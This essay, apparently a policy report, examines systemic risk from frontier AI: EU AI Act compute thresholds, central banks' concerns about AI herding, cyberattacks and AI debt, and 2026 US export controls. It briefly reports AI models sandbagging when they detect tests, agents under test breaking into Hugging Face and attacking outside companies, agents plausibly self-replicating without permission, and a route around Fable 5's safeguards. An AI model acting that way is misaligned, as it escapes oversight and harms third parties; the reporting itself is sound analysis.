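Regulators cannot easily tell which models are the most advanced, so the Act uses a proxy. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the elementary sums that computers perform. A common rule of thumb is

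operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the numbers that training adjusts and tokens are the pieces of text the model learns from. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the threshold. The Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model below it, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

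As computing gets cheaper, more ordinary models will exceed the threshold. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's guidance on these duties assumed that the duties would apply to only 5 to 15 providers. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might exceed the threshold within a few years and suggested updating it, among other remedies.

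Better algorithms cause the opposite problem, because they let developers reach the same capability with less computation. If the amount needed fell by a factor of four each year, a capability that took 10²⁵ operations in 2024 would take 10²⁵ / 4² ≈ 6 × 10²³ in 2026. A model trained with that smaller amount would fall outside the presumption but be just as dangerous. The Act partly permits this, because its definition is tied to the most advanced models and shifts as they improve. Hacker and colleagues call this a "moving target problem", because a model can lose its systemic-risk status when rivals overtake it, even if its use has not changed.

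Moving the threshold to fix either problem would worsen the other. If the Commission raised it to exclude ordinary models, more of the capable models that developers had trained efficiently would also escape the presumption. If the Commission lowered it to catch those capable models, the duties would apply to even more ordinary ones.

Capability tests would address the law's concern more directly, but a model that detects a test may deliberately do badly. It cannot change how much computation its developer used, so computation is probably still the better first filter, with capability tests to catch what it misses. Article 51 requires the Commission to update the thresholds and add benchmarks when algorithmic improvements make this necessary. The text still set the threshold at 10²⁵ on 27 July 2026.

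### What providers must do

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out a procedure for complying with the law. The Code is voluntary, but following it is a recognised way to show compliance. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it. X signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign.

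A signatory first writes a framework that explains how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. Before releasing a model, it identifies the systemic risks, as the Act defines them, writes scenarios for each, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. If a risk exceeds the limits in its framework, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again. It must also protect the model from theft and send a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. After release, it monitors the model and reports serious incidents.

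Every signatory must assess four risks. The first is that a model makes it easier to carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, or contributes to accidents with such materials. The second is loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The third is cyber offence, in which a model helps with large and sophisticated cyberattacks. The fourth is harmful manipulation, the use of persuasion or deception to distort what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do.

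In Ocasio's terms, the four risks are always on the provider's agenda, but other risks have to pass a further test. The provider lists risks from five broad types, including risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, and then judges which of them meet the Act's conditions. Its staff will therefore study biological weapons whatever they think of the danger, but will study discrimination in depth only if they conclude that it is specific to advanced capabilities.

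We expect providers to build their procedures around the four risks. An early sign is METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from an organisation that evaluates AI models. It draws mainly on the Code's safety chapter, and its stated purpose is to address "potential catastrophic risks". It is harder to establish whether providers neglect the remaining risks, because the AI Office receives their full reports and the public sees at most summaries.

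### Thirteen categories in the research literature

*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez et al., 2024) reviews academic literature to see what scholars meant by systemic risk from AI. The team tested two sets of search terms on samples of the results and chose the set that returned relevant documents more often (24.8% of the time, against 13.4%). Using it to search three scholarly databases, they found 1,781 documents, or 1,452 without duplicates. Three researchers independently screened every title and abstract, which left 112 documents to check in full, and they kept 86. From a rapid reading of these, they drew up 13 categories and 50 sources of risk.

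The table matches their categories with the Code. The matches are approximate, because the two lists divide the subject differently.

| Category in Uuk and colleagues | Risk that providers must always assess | Related examples elsewhere in the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Loss of control | – |
| Warfare | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | – |
| Security | Cyber offence, but not arms races or instability between states | Critical infrastructure |
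| Information | Harmful manipulation, in part | False content |
| Democracy | Harmful manipulation, in part | Democratic processes |
| Fundamental rights | Harmful manipulation, in part | Privacy, free expression |
| Discrimination | None | Non-discrimination |
| Economy | None | Economic security |
| Environment | None | The environment |
| Harms to non-humans | None | Non-human welfare |
| Power | None | Concentration of power |
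| Governance | None | None |
| Irreversible change | None | Only as a feature that can make a risk more serious |

Seven categories have no real counterpart among the four mandatory risks. One of the seven, the economy, includes instability in the financial system, which is what "systemic risk" originally meant.

The review cannot show that the mandatory list is too short, because Uuk and colleagues recorded which risks academics discussed without judging how plausible they were, and many of the documents had not been peer-reviewed. Some categories would also be hard for a provider to assess. "Governance", for example, means that regulators fail to keep up with AI, and a company can hardly test its model for that. The review is also not independent of the law, since the researchers adopted the Act's definition and used its examples to choose search terms.

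A second study from 2024 shows how much the categories depend on who chooses them. For a survey of experts, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) also sorted the risks mentioned in the Act into four groups: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, threats to public health and safety (including weapons), and harmful bias and discrimination. It had a separate group for discrimination but none for loss of control, which the Act also mentions.

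The Code's four risks were a compromise. According to Hacker and colleagues, negotiators disagreed about whether to concentrate on extreme dangers or give equal weight to fundamental rights, which would have made providers' costs harder to predict. A short list helps because a safety team that had to study thirteen subjects might study all of them badly. But the list reflects what seemed most dangerous to the negotiators, much as British planners' scenarios reflected their experience of influenza.

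### The Digital Services Act and four levels of risk

Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, applies the term "systemic risk" to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, regardless of how advanced their technology is. The law lists areas they must examine but does not define the term. These areas include illegal content, fundamental rights such as non-discrimination, elections and public security, and the health and wellbeing of users, especially children. A large platform must therefore always consider discrimination, whereas an AI provider may conclude that discrimination falls outside the AI Act's definition of systemic risk.

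The two laws can treat false statements by AI models, often called hallucinations, differently. Hacker and colleagues cite a study in which the rate was 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for its successor, GPT-4. Because the newer model made fewer such errors, it is hard to argue that the risk is specific to the most advanced models. The risk might still be greater with a better model if people believe its errors more readily. The Digital Services Act does not require the risk to be specific to advanced models. If a company builds a model into its large search engine and the model invents facts about a candidate, the company has to consider the effect on elections.

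Hacker and colleagues sort systemic risks from AI into four levels:

- A single model causes widespread harm because many organisations depend on it, for example if its biased output influences hiring and lending at the same time.
- Several models fail together, perhaps because their developers trained them on similar data.
- A model and a platform amplify each other's effects. Grok, the AI model on the social network X, produced sexual images of people without their consent, and the network spread them.
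- An institution builds AI into its decisions and entrenches an error, as when police send more patrols to places where biased records show more crime.

They argue that the Digital Services Act identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does. The Grok case supports this argument for platforms, since the Commission opened an investigation of X under the Digital Services Act in January 2026 (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). But the Digital Services Act also assigns its duties to one company at a time, and it does not cover a bank or a police force that uses AI. Other scholars object to its open list because they fear that without a definition, platforms and politicians will bargain over what the law means. Atoosa Kasirzadeh co-wrote both this paper and the review of 13 categories, so their similar criticisms are not wholly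 independent.

### Single models and their interactions

Recital 110 of the AI Act, part of its explanatory introduction, mentions events that could set off a chain reaction across a whole city or field of activity. The Code lists collusion and poor coordination between AI models as possible sources of risk, along with the number of businesses that use a model. The strongest complaint against the Act, that it examines models one at a time, therefore goes too far as a description of the text. The complaint contrasts the Act with decades of research on finance, which have found systemic risk in the links between institutions.

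The complaint is more convincing about who has to look for the risk. If ten banks all take advice from one model, its provider can see this and test whether they would all receive the same advice at once. If the banks instead use five models from five providers, trained on similar data, each provider has only two of the banks as customers and could honestly report a small risk, although all ten might sell together. Someone would have to compare the five models or watch the banks to notice the danger. Even then, the danger might not meet the legal definition, since less capable models could cause the same rush to sell.

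The law still has good reason to focus on single models, because a legal duty needs a person or company to carry it out and a property that someone can test. A provider can measure how much its model helps a novice to make a pathogen, and the AI Office can fine a provider that doesn't try. But no provider can remove a danger that arises only in combination with its competitors' models. Recital 111, in the copy on a Future of Life Institute website, also requires thresholds to be strong predictors of capability and systemic risk. Regulators have no comparable measure for a group of models.

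Hacker and colleagues agree that a clear threshold can spare small companies and direct enforcement towards the most likely sources of harm. But they object that the Act builds these practical limits into the definition of systemic risk, which implies that only the most advanced models can create it. They would define the risk broadly and state separately which providers have duties.

A broad definition would be clearer, but without a duty attached it would give few people a reason to study the risks it added. The duty to look for simultaneous failures would have to fall on an authority that can see many users at once, as the European Systemic Risk Board does in finance. The AI Office could also compare providers' reports, if it had the staff. In 2025 the experts who led the drafting of the Code warned that urgent deadlines took up the office's staff time and that following developments at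 the frontier was "nobody's job". Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by November 2026 the office was presenting a review of capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to an advisory forum.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began. The Code's drafters had called for 100 staff in the office's AI safety unit.

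An amendment in July 2026 left the rules on systemic risk essentially unchanged. It postponed separate duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as those in regulated products, and banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The Commission's text of Article 51 shows no change in how the law classifies models. Just before enforcement began, the Commission named threats to fundamental rights alongside the four mandatory risks, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. Commission officials may therefore expect more from providers than the Code's short list suggests.

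An incident in July had already drawn attention to two of the four risks, loss of control and cyberattacks. AI agents running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing them. At least some of the Code's priorities were therefore well chosen. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), the models had created more than 700 agents that worked together. Interactions between agents mattered a great deal, but a single company was responsible for all the agents, so it was clear which company to question under the law.

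In late August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Some covered security, outside testing and monitoring after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, later said the risks were mainly in cybersecurity for now, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

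In early November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had also attacked outside companies during tests. The questions included how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. Virkkunen told reporters that both companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. The Federal Reserve had likewise lacked an overall picture of Long-Term Capital Management's dealings in 1998. Virkkunen added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

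## How financial authorities came to treat AI as a systemic risk, 2024–2026

Financial authorities also watch for systemic risk from AI, in the broader sense of the term used in finance. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates this work among authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) monitors the EU's financial system as a whole, and the European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the largest banks in the euro area. In Britain, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee watches for systemic risk.

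By the end of 2025, economists and officials had described five main ways AI could contribute to a financial crisis. It could lead banks to act alike, speed up a panic, and make banks dependent on the same few suppliers. Investors could borrow too much to buy AI shares and build data centres, and criminals or hostile states could use AI to attack banks' computers. Officials at first discussed cyberattack as just one of the five, but by August 2026 the FSB's chair was calling it the most immediate concern.

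### The decision to run or stay

*Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) begins with how banks behave under stress. A bank tries to make a profit on perhaps 999 days out of 1,000 and to survive on the other one. When a shock arrives, it can run, by selling risky assets and calling in loans, or it can stay and perhaps buy while prices are low. Running is the right choice only if a crisis follows.

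A bank can have good reason to run even if it thinks a crisis is unlikely. Let p be the probability of a crisis, L the extra loss from staying through one, and c the cost of running needlessly. Running is cheaper on average if

p × L > (1 − p) × c, or p > c / (c + L).

If staying through a crisis would cost a bank €50 million and a needless sale would cost it €2 million, the bank should sell once the probability of a crisis exceeds 2/52, or about 4%.

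That probability depends on what other banks do, because each sale gives the remaining banks more reason to sell. Economists call this a strategic complementarity. The first bank to sell gets the best price and the last may go bankrupt, so each tries to sell first.

Human traders read the same news differently and decide at different times, so some are still buying when others start to sell. Banks that use the same AI model may all arrive at the same estimate of p. A small change in the evidence could then move them all from 3%, where they stay in the market, to 5%, where they run, leaving no buyers. Danielsson and Uthemann expect a crisis that AI amplifies to unfold in minutes or hours, rather than the days or weeks that earlier crises took. A central bank would have little time to decide whom to lend to and on what terms.

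AI could also calm markets. If the software classifies a shock as mild, it will buy, and prices will recover. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to smooth out ordinary fluctuations and make extreme ones worse. If they are right, supervisors could not tell from a few quiet years whether AI had made the system safer or more fragile.

AI may also be least reliable during a crisis, when the most depends on it. It learns from past data, but systemic crises are rare and differ in their details. Nobody has data on how banks will react to the next one, and the banks themselves probably don't know. A trading system could therefore perform well for years, earn its owners' trust and then give them bad advice in a crisis. A 2025 report by the ESRB's scientific advisers, summarised in Cecchetti and Lumsdaine's *AI and Systemic Risk*, lists eleven features of AI that could worsen a crisis, including this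 kind of excessive trust, the uniformity of models and the speed of automated reactions.

The evidence for herding by AI is indirect. Danielsson and Uthemann knew of no notable crisis that AI had caused, so they argued from older trading programs, which they blame for the stock market crash of 19 October 1987 and several later "flash crashes". These events show that automated selling can trigger more selling. But unlike AI, the older programs could not learn from their competitors, and it is unclear whether learning would make matters better or worse. Danielsson and Uthemann also cite the 1987 crash as an example of prices falling too far, so more capable software might have bought that day instead of selling.

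Few firms yet let AI trade by itself. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) found that trading firms used the more autonomous kinds of AI mainly for research, coding and surveillance. The Bank is also helping to build Project Logos, a more direct test in which AI agents manage portfolios in a simulated market while central banks observe them. It would be useful to compare a market whose agents all run on one model with a market whose agents run on several. If the single-model market crashed more often, that would support the worry about shared models, but if both crashed equally often, asking banks to use different models would not help much.

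In November the Bank's Financial Policy Committee examined how AI agents at different institutions might respond to similar information. It warned that the agents could make markets more volatile and strain liquidity, the supply of ready cash, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). For example, if many customers let AI agents manage their savings, the agents could all withdraw money from one bank within minutes of a negative news report.

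Danielsson and Uthemann propose that authorities build their own AI systems, connect them directly to private firms' systems, and ask how those would respond to various shocks. An authority could then learn, for example, that ten banks would all sell, which none of the ten could find out alone. The two economists admit that firms would learn to game such a system. The answers would also be useful only if the firms' systems acted the same way in a real panic as in the exercise.

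### Suppliers in common

In April 2025 the Bank of England published a paper on four ways AI could threaten financial stability. Banks and insurers could use it for important decisions, traders could use it in markets, attackers could use it against financial firms, and those firms could come to depend on the same AI suppliers. The last danger resembles the earlier example of ten banks that share one supplier of payment software. A bank can examine its own contracts, but it cannot see how many of its rivals rely on the same company, or which suppliers that company relies on.

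EU law requires most financial firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers. The ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) cautions that these registers may miss companies further down the supply chain and open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. Even an authority that collected every register could therefore lack a full list of the suppliers and software that firms depend on.

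Britain has given its regulators power to oversee "critical third parties" directly, but the authorities were slow to use it. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee said that the Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in financial markets, were not doing enough about AI. An FCA official had argued that existing rules were strong enough that AI did not need new ones. That may be true, but the power to oversee suppliers offers no protection until the authorities designate which suppliers it covers. City AM's *UK financial system exposed to 'serious harm' from AI risks* reported that ministers had told the committee they had not designated a single technology company more than a year after the powers took effect.

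By then, an outage at Amazon Web Services had disrupted the British banks Lloyds and Halifax. The committee wanted the main AI and cloud companies designated by the end of 2026. In July the Bank was still stressing the importance of putting the regime into operation. In November, after outages at Microsoft and Google, it again told financial firms to avoid depending on one provider of critical software.

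### Less time to repair software

Most software contains flaws that an intruder could use. Researchers who find one usually tell the software's maker privately and often allow 90 days for a repair, or patch, before publishing the flaw. Attackers used to need days or weeks after publication to develop a working attack. Banks relied on this delay to rank flaws by how dangerous they were, test the patches and install the most urgent ones first.

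According to the ESRB, the most capable models can reduce attackers' work to hours. A patch can help attackers, because comparing the new code with the old reveals where the flaw was. Any bank that has not installed the patch is then easier to attack than it was before the patch was released.

AI also finds more flaws. The security company Palo Alto Networks usually reports fewer than five a month in its own products. The Bank of England notes that it reported 26 in May 2026, most of them found by AI. Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, about 20 times its normal rate. These fixes make software safer only once somebody installs them. Suppose a bank can test and install 20 urgent patches a month, and the number it receives rises from 10 to 30. Its backlog grows by 10 a month, so after a year its systems have 120 known flaws that attackers could use. The bank could catch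 up by skipping the tests, but an untested patch can cause a failure. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world, at an estimated cost of more than $5 billion to the 500 largest American companies alone.

Authorities had long assumed that most cyberattacks would hurt one firm and leave the financial system intact. According to the ESRB's note, this assumption had held because sophisticated attacks were expensive, seldom succeeded and rarely overlapped. AI makes them cheaper and easier to coordinate. Because banks use much of the same software, an attacker who finds one flaw may be able to break into many banks. Withdrawals and missed payments could then spread the trouble to healthy banks.

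The clearest evidence of what the models can do comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests them. It built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture, and estimates that a person would need 20 hours to do it. Models from the end of 2025 completed 34% of the steps on average, and those announced in spring 2026 could complete all of them. But the network had no staff defending it, so the result is better evidence about neglected systems than about a large bank's. The Bank of England nevertheless advised firms not to rely on the models' remaining weaknesses, because AI had overcome others faster than many experts expected.

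Attackers may not need the best models. John Strand, who owns Black Hills Information Security, told Global Security Mag that many open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, can already find flaws and automate attacks, though more slowly. He has a commercial interest in making banks worry about such attacks, but the Bank of England also cites evidence that open-weight models may be only four to eight months behind the best closed ones and that users can often remove their safeguards easily.

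If Strand is right, a developer that withholds its newest model gives banks a few months to prepare but does not remove the danger. The ESRB's definition of a frontier model partly answers his objection because it includes any advanced general-purpose model that can materially affect cyber operations. In either case, the practical advice is to find and fix flaws before attackers do, especially in software from outside suppliers.

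### Borrowing to bet on AI

AI companies make up about half the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, up from a quarter in 2022. The index makes up about half the value of the world's shares, so roughly a quarter of the world's stock market depends heavily on hopes for AI.

Unlike most buyers of technology shares before the bust of 2001, many of today's investors use borrowed money. The Bank of England reports that the balances hedge funds hold with the brokers who finance their share trading have risen by about 40% in a year. Small investors are buying leveraged exchange-traded funds, which multiply the market's gain or loss each day. If such a fund has leverage m and holds E of its investors' money, a market return of r obliges it to trade

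m × (m − 1) × r × E

to restore its leverage. A fund with leverage of 2 and $100 million from investors must sell $20 million of shares after a 10% fall, on a day when prices are already dropping. After a rise it must buy, which adds to the boom. American funds of this kind hold about $200 billion. If that were all investors' money and every fund had leverage of 2, a 5% fall would make them sell about $20 billion. They are still small beside the $15 trillion in ordinary exchange-traded funds.

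Companies have also begun to borrow heavily to build data centres. The five biggest spenders, often called hyperscalers, are Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Milliken and Seers reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the five were on course to issue more than $305 billion of debt in 2026. The ECB estimated that technology giants had a further $4 trillion or more in off-balance-sheet commitments, according to Realtid's *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk*.

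Much of this debt lasts more than ten years, and the most advanced chips may be out of date well before then. So far, most of the long-term borrowing has paid for buildings rather than the chips inside them. But a building that cannot power or cool the latest chips also loses value. If a data centre earns less than expected in its sixth year, its owner will still have years of repayments to make.

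Some of the money invested in AI also returns to the investor as revenue. For example, a chipmaker might invest $10 billion in an AI developer that spends it all on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker's revenue would rise by $10 billion, and investors would take this as evidence of strong demand. If the developer's customers then spent less than expected, the chipmaker would lose a buyer and much of its investment at the same time. A bank that had lent to both companies, thinking this spread its risk, would find that both loans depended on the same customers.

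The Bank of England estimated what would happen if investors lost faith in AI. In its scenario, American shares fall by 45% over six quarters, the extra interest companies pay over safe borrowers rises by 3.5 percentage points, and the dollar weakens. This reduces UK output by 2.2 percentage points, with about half of the reduction coming from more expensive credit and 36% from lower share prices. The Bank's analysis included credit markets, which the Federal Reserve's forecasting model had largely left out before 2008.

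British banks had already passed stress tests that covered a downturn of this size. But in the scenario, the markets for British and American government bonds keep working normally, and the Bank acknowledges that the consequences could be worse if they did not. Hedge funds borrow to invest in both shares and bonds, and a fund that loses heavily on AI shares may sell government bonds to raise cash. The estimate of 2.2 points does not include the damage if many funds did this at once.

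A small version of the shock came in the autumn of 2026, when doubts about AI companies helped push major share indices down by 4–6% in three months. Reuters reported that the effects on other markets were limited. This is only mildly reassuring, because a fall of that size would not force many borrowers to sell.

In its review that November, the ECB compared the rapid move to debt with both the dotcom boom and the American housing boom, but did not call AI a bubble. According to UA.News' *ECB warns of AI borrowing and public debt risks in euro area*, euro area banks had promised a modest €24.3 billion of finance to 165 large companies in the AI supply chain. The Brussels Times (2026) reported that the ECB considered the banks well placed to absorb a shock, but saw greater weakness among investment funds and other non-bank firms, where safeguards are less developed.

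### How cyberattack came to the top of the list

Officials already knew about most of these dangers at the end of 2025. That October, an FSB (2025) report to G20 finance ministers described authorities' monitoring of AI adoption in finance as still at an early stage. According to the BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk*, the Bank cited forecasts in December that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over five years, with about half the money coming from outside sources, mostly through borrowing.

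In April 2026 the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, wrote to the G20's ministers again. He named government bond markets, asset valuations and private credit (loans from funds instead of banks) as the areas to watch. AI played a part in the last two, but the FSB's summary of the letter (2026) does not mention it. Counting mentions would therefore understate how much attention AI was receiving under other headings. The count would be accurate for cyberattack, which was not among the three areas.

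Bailey is also governor of the Bank of England. In that role, he said the same month that he saw major cybersecurity risks in Mythos, a new Anthropic model, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026). His mental model can hardly explain the difference between the two messages, since both were his. The letter went to ministers preoccupied with a war in the Middle East and its effect on energy prices, and FSB staff may have drafted it before Mythos appeared. Both explanations fit Ocasio's claim that what people attend to depends on the channel they are using.

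Other authorities soon reached the same view. On 15 May the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA said that the cyber capabilities of current frontier models exceeded those of a skilled practitioner. The ESRB's board raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June (ESRB, *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system*, 2026).

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) adopted a formal warning on 25 June and published it on 7 July. *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board* (2026) stated that there was no fully effective way to limit the risk, and that attackers would probably benefit more than defenders in the short to medium term. It also noted that nearly all the leading developers were outside the EU, so European banks could not count on access to the best models for their own defence. The warning gave banks no deadline,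 but the ECB told the largest ones to submit plans for dealing with the threat by 31 October (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026).

Bailey's next letter to the G20, published on 31 August, identified the effect of frontier AI on cyber risk as "the most immediate concern" (FSB, 2026). Central Banking's *Bailey warns AI could crash global financial system* noted that this focus departed from his previous two letters. Bailey also said that many countries had no system for managing the deployment of advanced models, Seers reported. The letter still discussed older concerns, including investments between AI companies and cloud providers and the chance that several vulnerabilities would be triggered at once, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026).

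By November, AI had a regular place in the authorities' work. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) lists 27 sections, boxes and special features in its contents, and five have AI in the title. Two of the three special features, about 30 pages in all, deal with AI.

The change was much quicker than the Fed's before 2008. The Fed shifted its attention only once markets were in distress, but this time a demonstration was enough. The new models had found many real flaws in software that banks use, and officials could check the results. A panic among AI traders can't be demonstrated in the same way, except in a simulation, because demonstrating it would mean causing it.

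The authorities also had procedures for dealing with cyberattacks, and those in Britain had been building tests and recovery rules since 2013. In a Bank of England survey from the first half of 2026, before the newest models appeared, 82% of respondents already put cyberattack among the five biggest risks to the UK financial system. In Ocasio's terms, the authorities had an answer ready, which gave the issue of cyberattacks an advantage. They had much less in place for AI traders that act alike.

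Both explanations are probably right, but it is hard to say how much each contributed. Herding by AI also deserved less attention in 2026 because few firms let AI trade unsupervised. If more firms start doing so and the authorities still have no test for herding, the lack of a ready procedure will look like the better explanation.

### What the authorities leave out

The Bank of England left the effect of AI on jobs out of its July analysis and said it would consider the subject in later work. The subject falls within the Bank's mandate, since banks lose money when borrowers lose their jobs, and the same report has a chapter on household debt. In December, the Bank had described a severe scenario in which unemployment doubled. The ECB's November review has a section on weaker demand for labour and vulnerable households.

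A standard stress test may miss the loan defaults that AI could cause, because it usually models a recession, in which output falls and most people who lose their jobs later find work again. If AI replaced office workers, jobs could disappear permanently while the economy grew, and many of the people affected would be borrowers whom banks had considered safe. A bank that had prepared for a recession would have modelled defaults by a different group of borrowers.

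Tax revenue raises a similar question. The Bank considers how AI could affect public debt mainly through growth: if AI disappoints, investors expect less growth and may demand higher interest from governments. But public finances could also suffer if AI succeeds. Suppose an economy produces 100, of which 60 is wages taxed at 30% and 40 is profits taxed at 20%. Revenue is

0.3 × 60 + 0.2 × 40 = 26.

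Suppose an economy of 100 consists of 60 in wages, taxed at 30%, and 40 in profits, taxed at 20%. If AI shifts 6 from wages to profits, tax revenue falls from 26 to 25.4 (0.3 × 54 + 0.2 × 46), although the economy is the same size. The economy would have to grow by about 2.4% to make up the difference. These rates are invented, and AI might easily add more growth than that. But a forecaster who looked only at growth would not notice that the government needed some of it just to keep revenue from falling.

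Loss of control over AI receives even less attention. Cecchetti and Lumsdaine treat it as hypothetical for now. The Bank's July report cites a finding by the evaluator METR that agents inside leading developers plausibly had the means to run copies of themselves without permission, though not robustly. The Bank took this as a sign that AI still lacked some of the skills needed for covert attacks on well-defended targets. Someone studying loss of control would be more interested that the agents could plausibly do this at all.

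The Bank's reading was reasonable for an assessment of cyberattacks, but its three scenarios for AI and cyber risk all involve people using AI to attack banks. The scenarios differ in how capable the models become, how fast attackers obtain them and how quickly firms adapt. They don't vary the kind of threat enough, just as British pandemic planners didn't vary the kind of disease enough. The Bank finished its report on 26 June. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, with no criminal group behind the attack.

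The FSB said in August that it was looking at what it could do "within its mandate and expertise". Mandates limit what these bodies can do. A central bank can make a commercial bank hold more capital or prove that it can recover from an attack, but it cannot order a developer to delay a model. Mandates explain less well what these bodies notice. Bailey used his August letter to urge governments to support the safe release of AI models, which the FSB does not control. In November he called for international cooperation, including with China, on testing models before and after release, according to Milliken and Seers. Officials could raise the loss of jobs or tax revenue in the same way.

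The categories they use may matter more. Cecchetti and Lumsdaine sort the effects of AI under five known sources of systemic risk:

- banks that owe money at short notice but cannot sell their assets quickly
- investments that many firms hold in common
- links between firms
- services that nobody else can provide
- borrowing

Danielsson and Uthemann likewise expect AI to amplify old causes of crises, because the same few weaknesses have been behind almost every crisis since 1763. This approach is sensible and helps officials recognise familiar dangers in a new technology, but it is little help with a danger that doesn't involve any of those weaknesses.

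Danielsson and Uthemann also point out that firms find ways round regulation, and that supervisors may discover this only once a crisis has begun. They call it "almost axiomatic" that crises happen where the authorities are not looking, since otherwise the authorities would have prevented them. Taken literally, that claim can never be wrong, so it cannot help officials decide where to look. The point about firms is more useful, because it suggests that officials should watch for AI borrowing that moves out of their sight. The OECD estimates that the share of private credit going to AI investment rose from 9% in 2024 to 34% in 2025.

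## How the United States and China made frontier AI a security matter in 2026

New AI models also alarmed the US and Chinese governments in 2026, and both began to treat frontier AI as a national security issue. In June the US Commerce Department used export controls to make the AI company Anthropic withdraw two models, one of which had been released to the public three days earlier. In November the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal warned that AI could threaten human survival.

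Security agencies have long experience with secrecy, export controls and weapons testing. These tools work best against an adversary who wants something dangerous and does not yet have it. Some dangers from AI involve such an adversary, but others don't involve an adversary.

### The models that changed official views

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find software flaws and work out how to exploit them. The company gave it only to selected partners, who used it to look for weaknesses in their own systems. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* describes Fable 5 as a version of Mythos with additional safeguards.

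In the UK government's tests, models announced in spring 2026 could capture an entire simulated company network. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that some people dismissed the restricted release of Mythos as a publicity stunt, a view that is hard to reconcile with those test results.

The harm AI had already done does not fully explain when officials became concerned. In late 2025, by Anthropic's own account, a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. Yet the American policy process that led to new rules in June began only with the Mythos announcement, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Officials may have responded differently to Mythos partly because the skill seemed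 to lie in the model itself, whereas the 2025 attackers had built their own software around a model, so officials could see that attack as the work of skilled people with a new tool.

### An order and a shutdown

On 2 June President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of models' cyber capabilities to decide which are "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to the law and national security website Lawfare. Critics of the draft feared that voluntary review could become a licensing system, and the final order states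 that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing.

Ten days later, at 5.21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the company needed a licence before it could provide Mythos or Fable to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone that evening.

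The government did not publish the letter. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the danger, but the company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had reportedly found it. Anthropic said the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. The company also said the method had turned up only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could find too.

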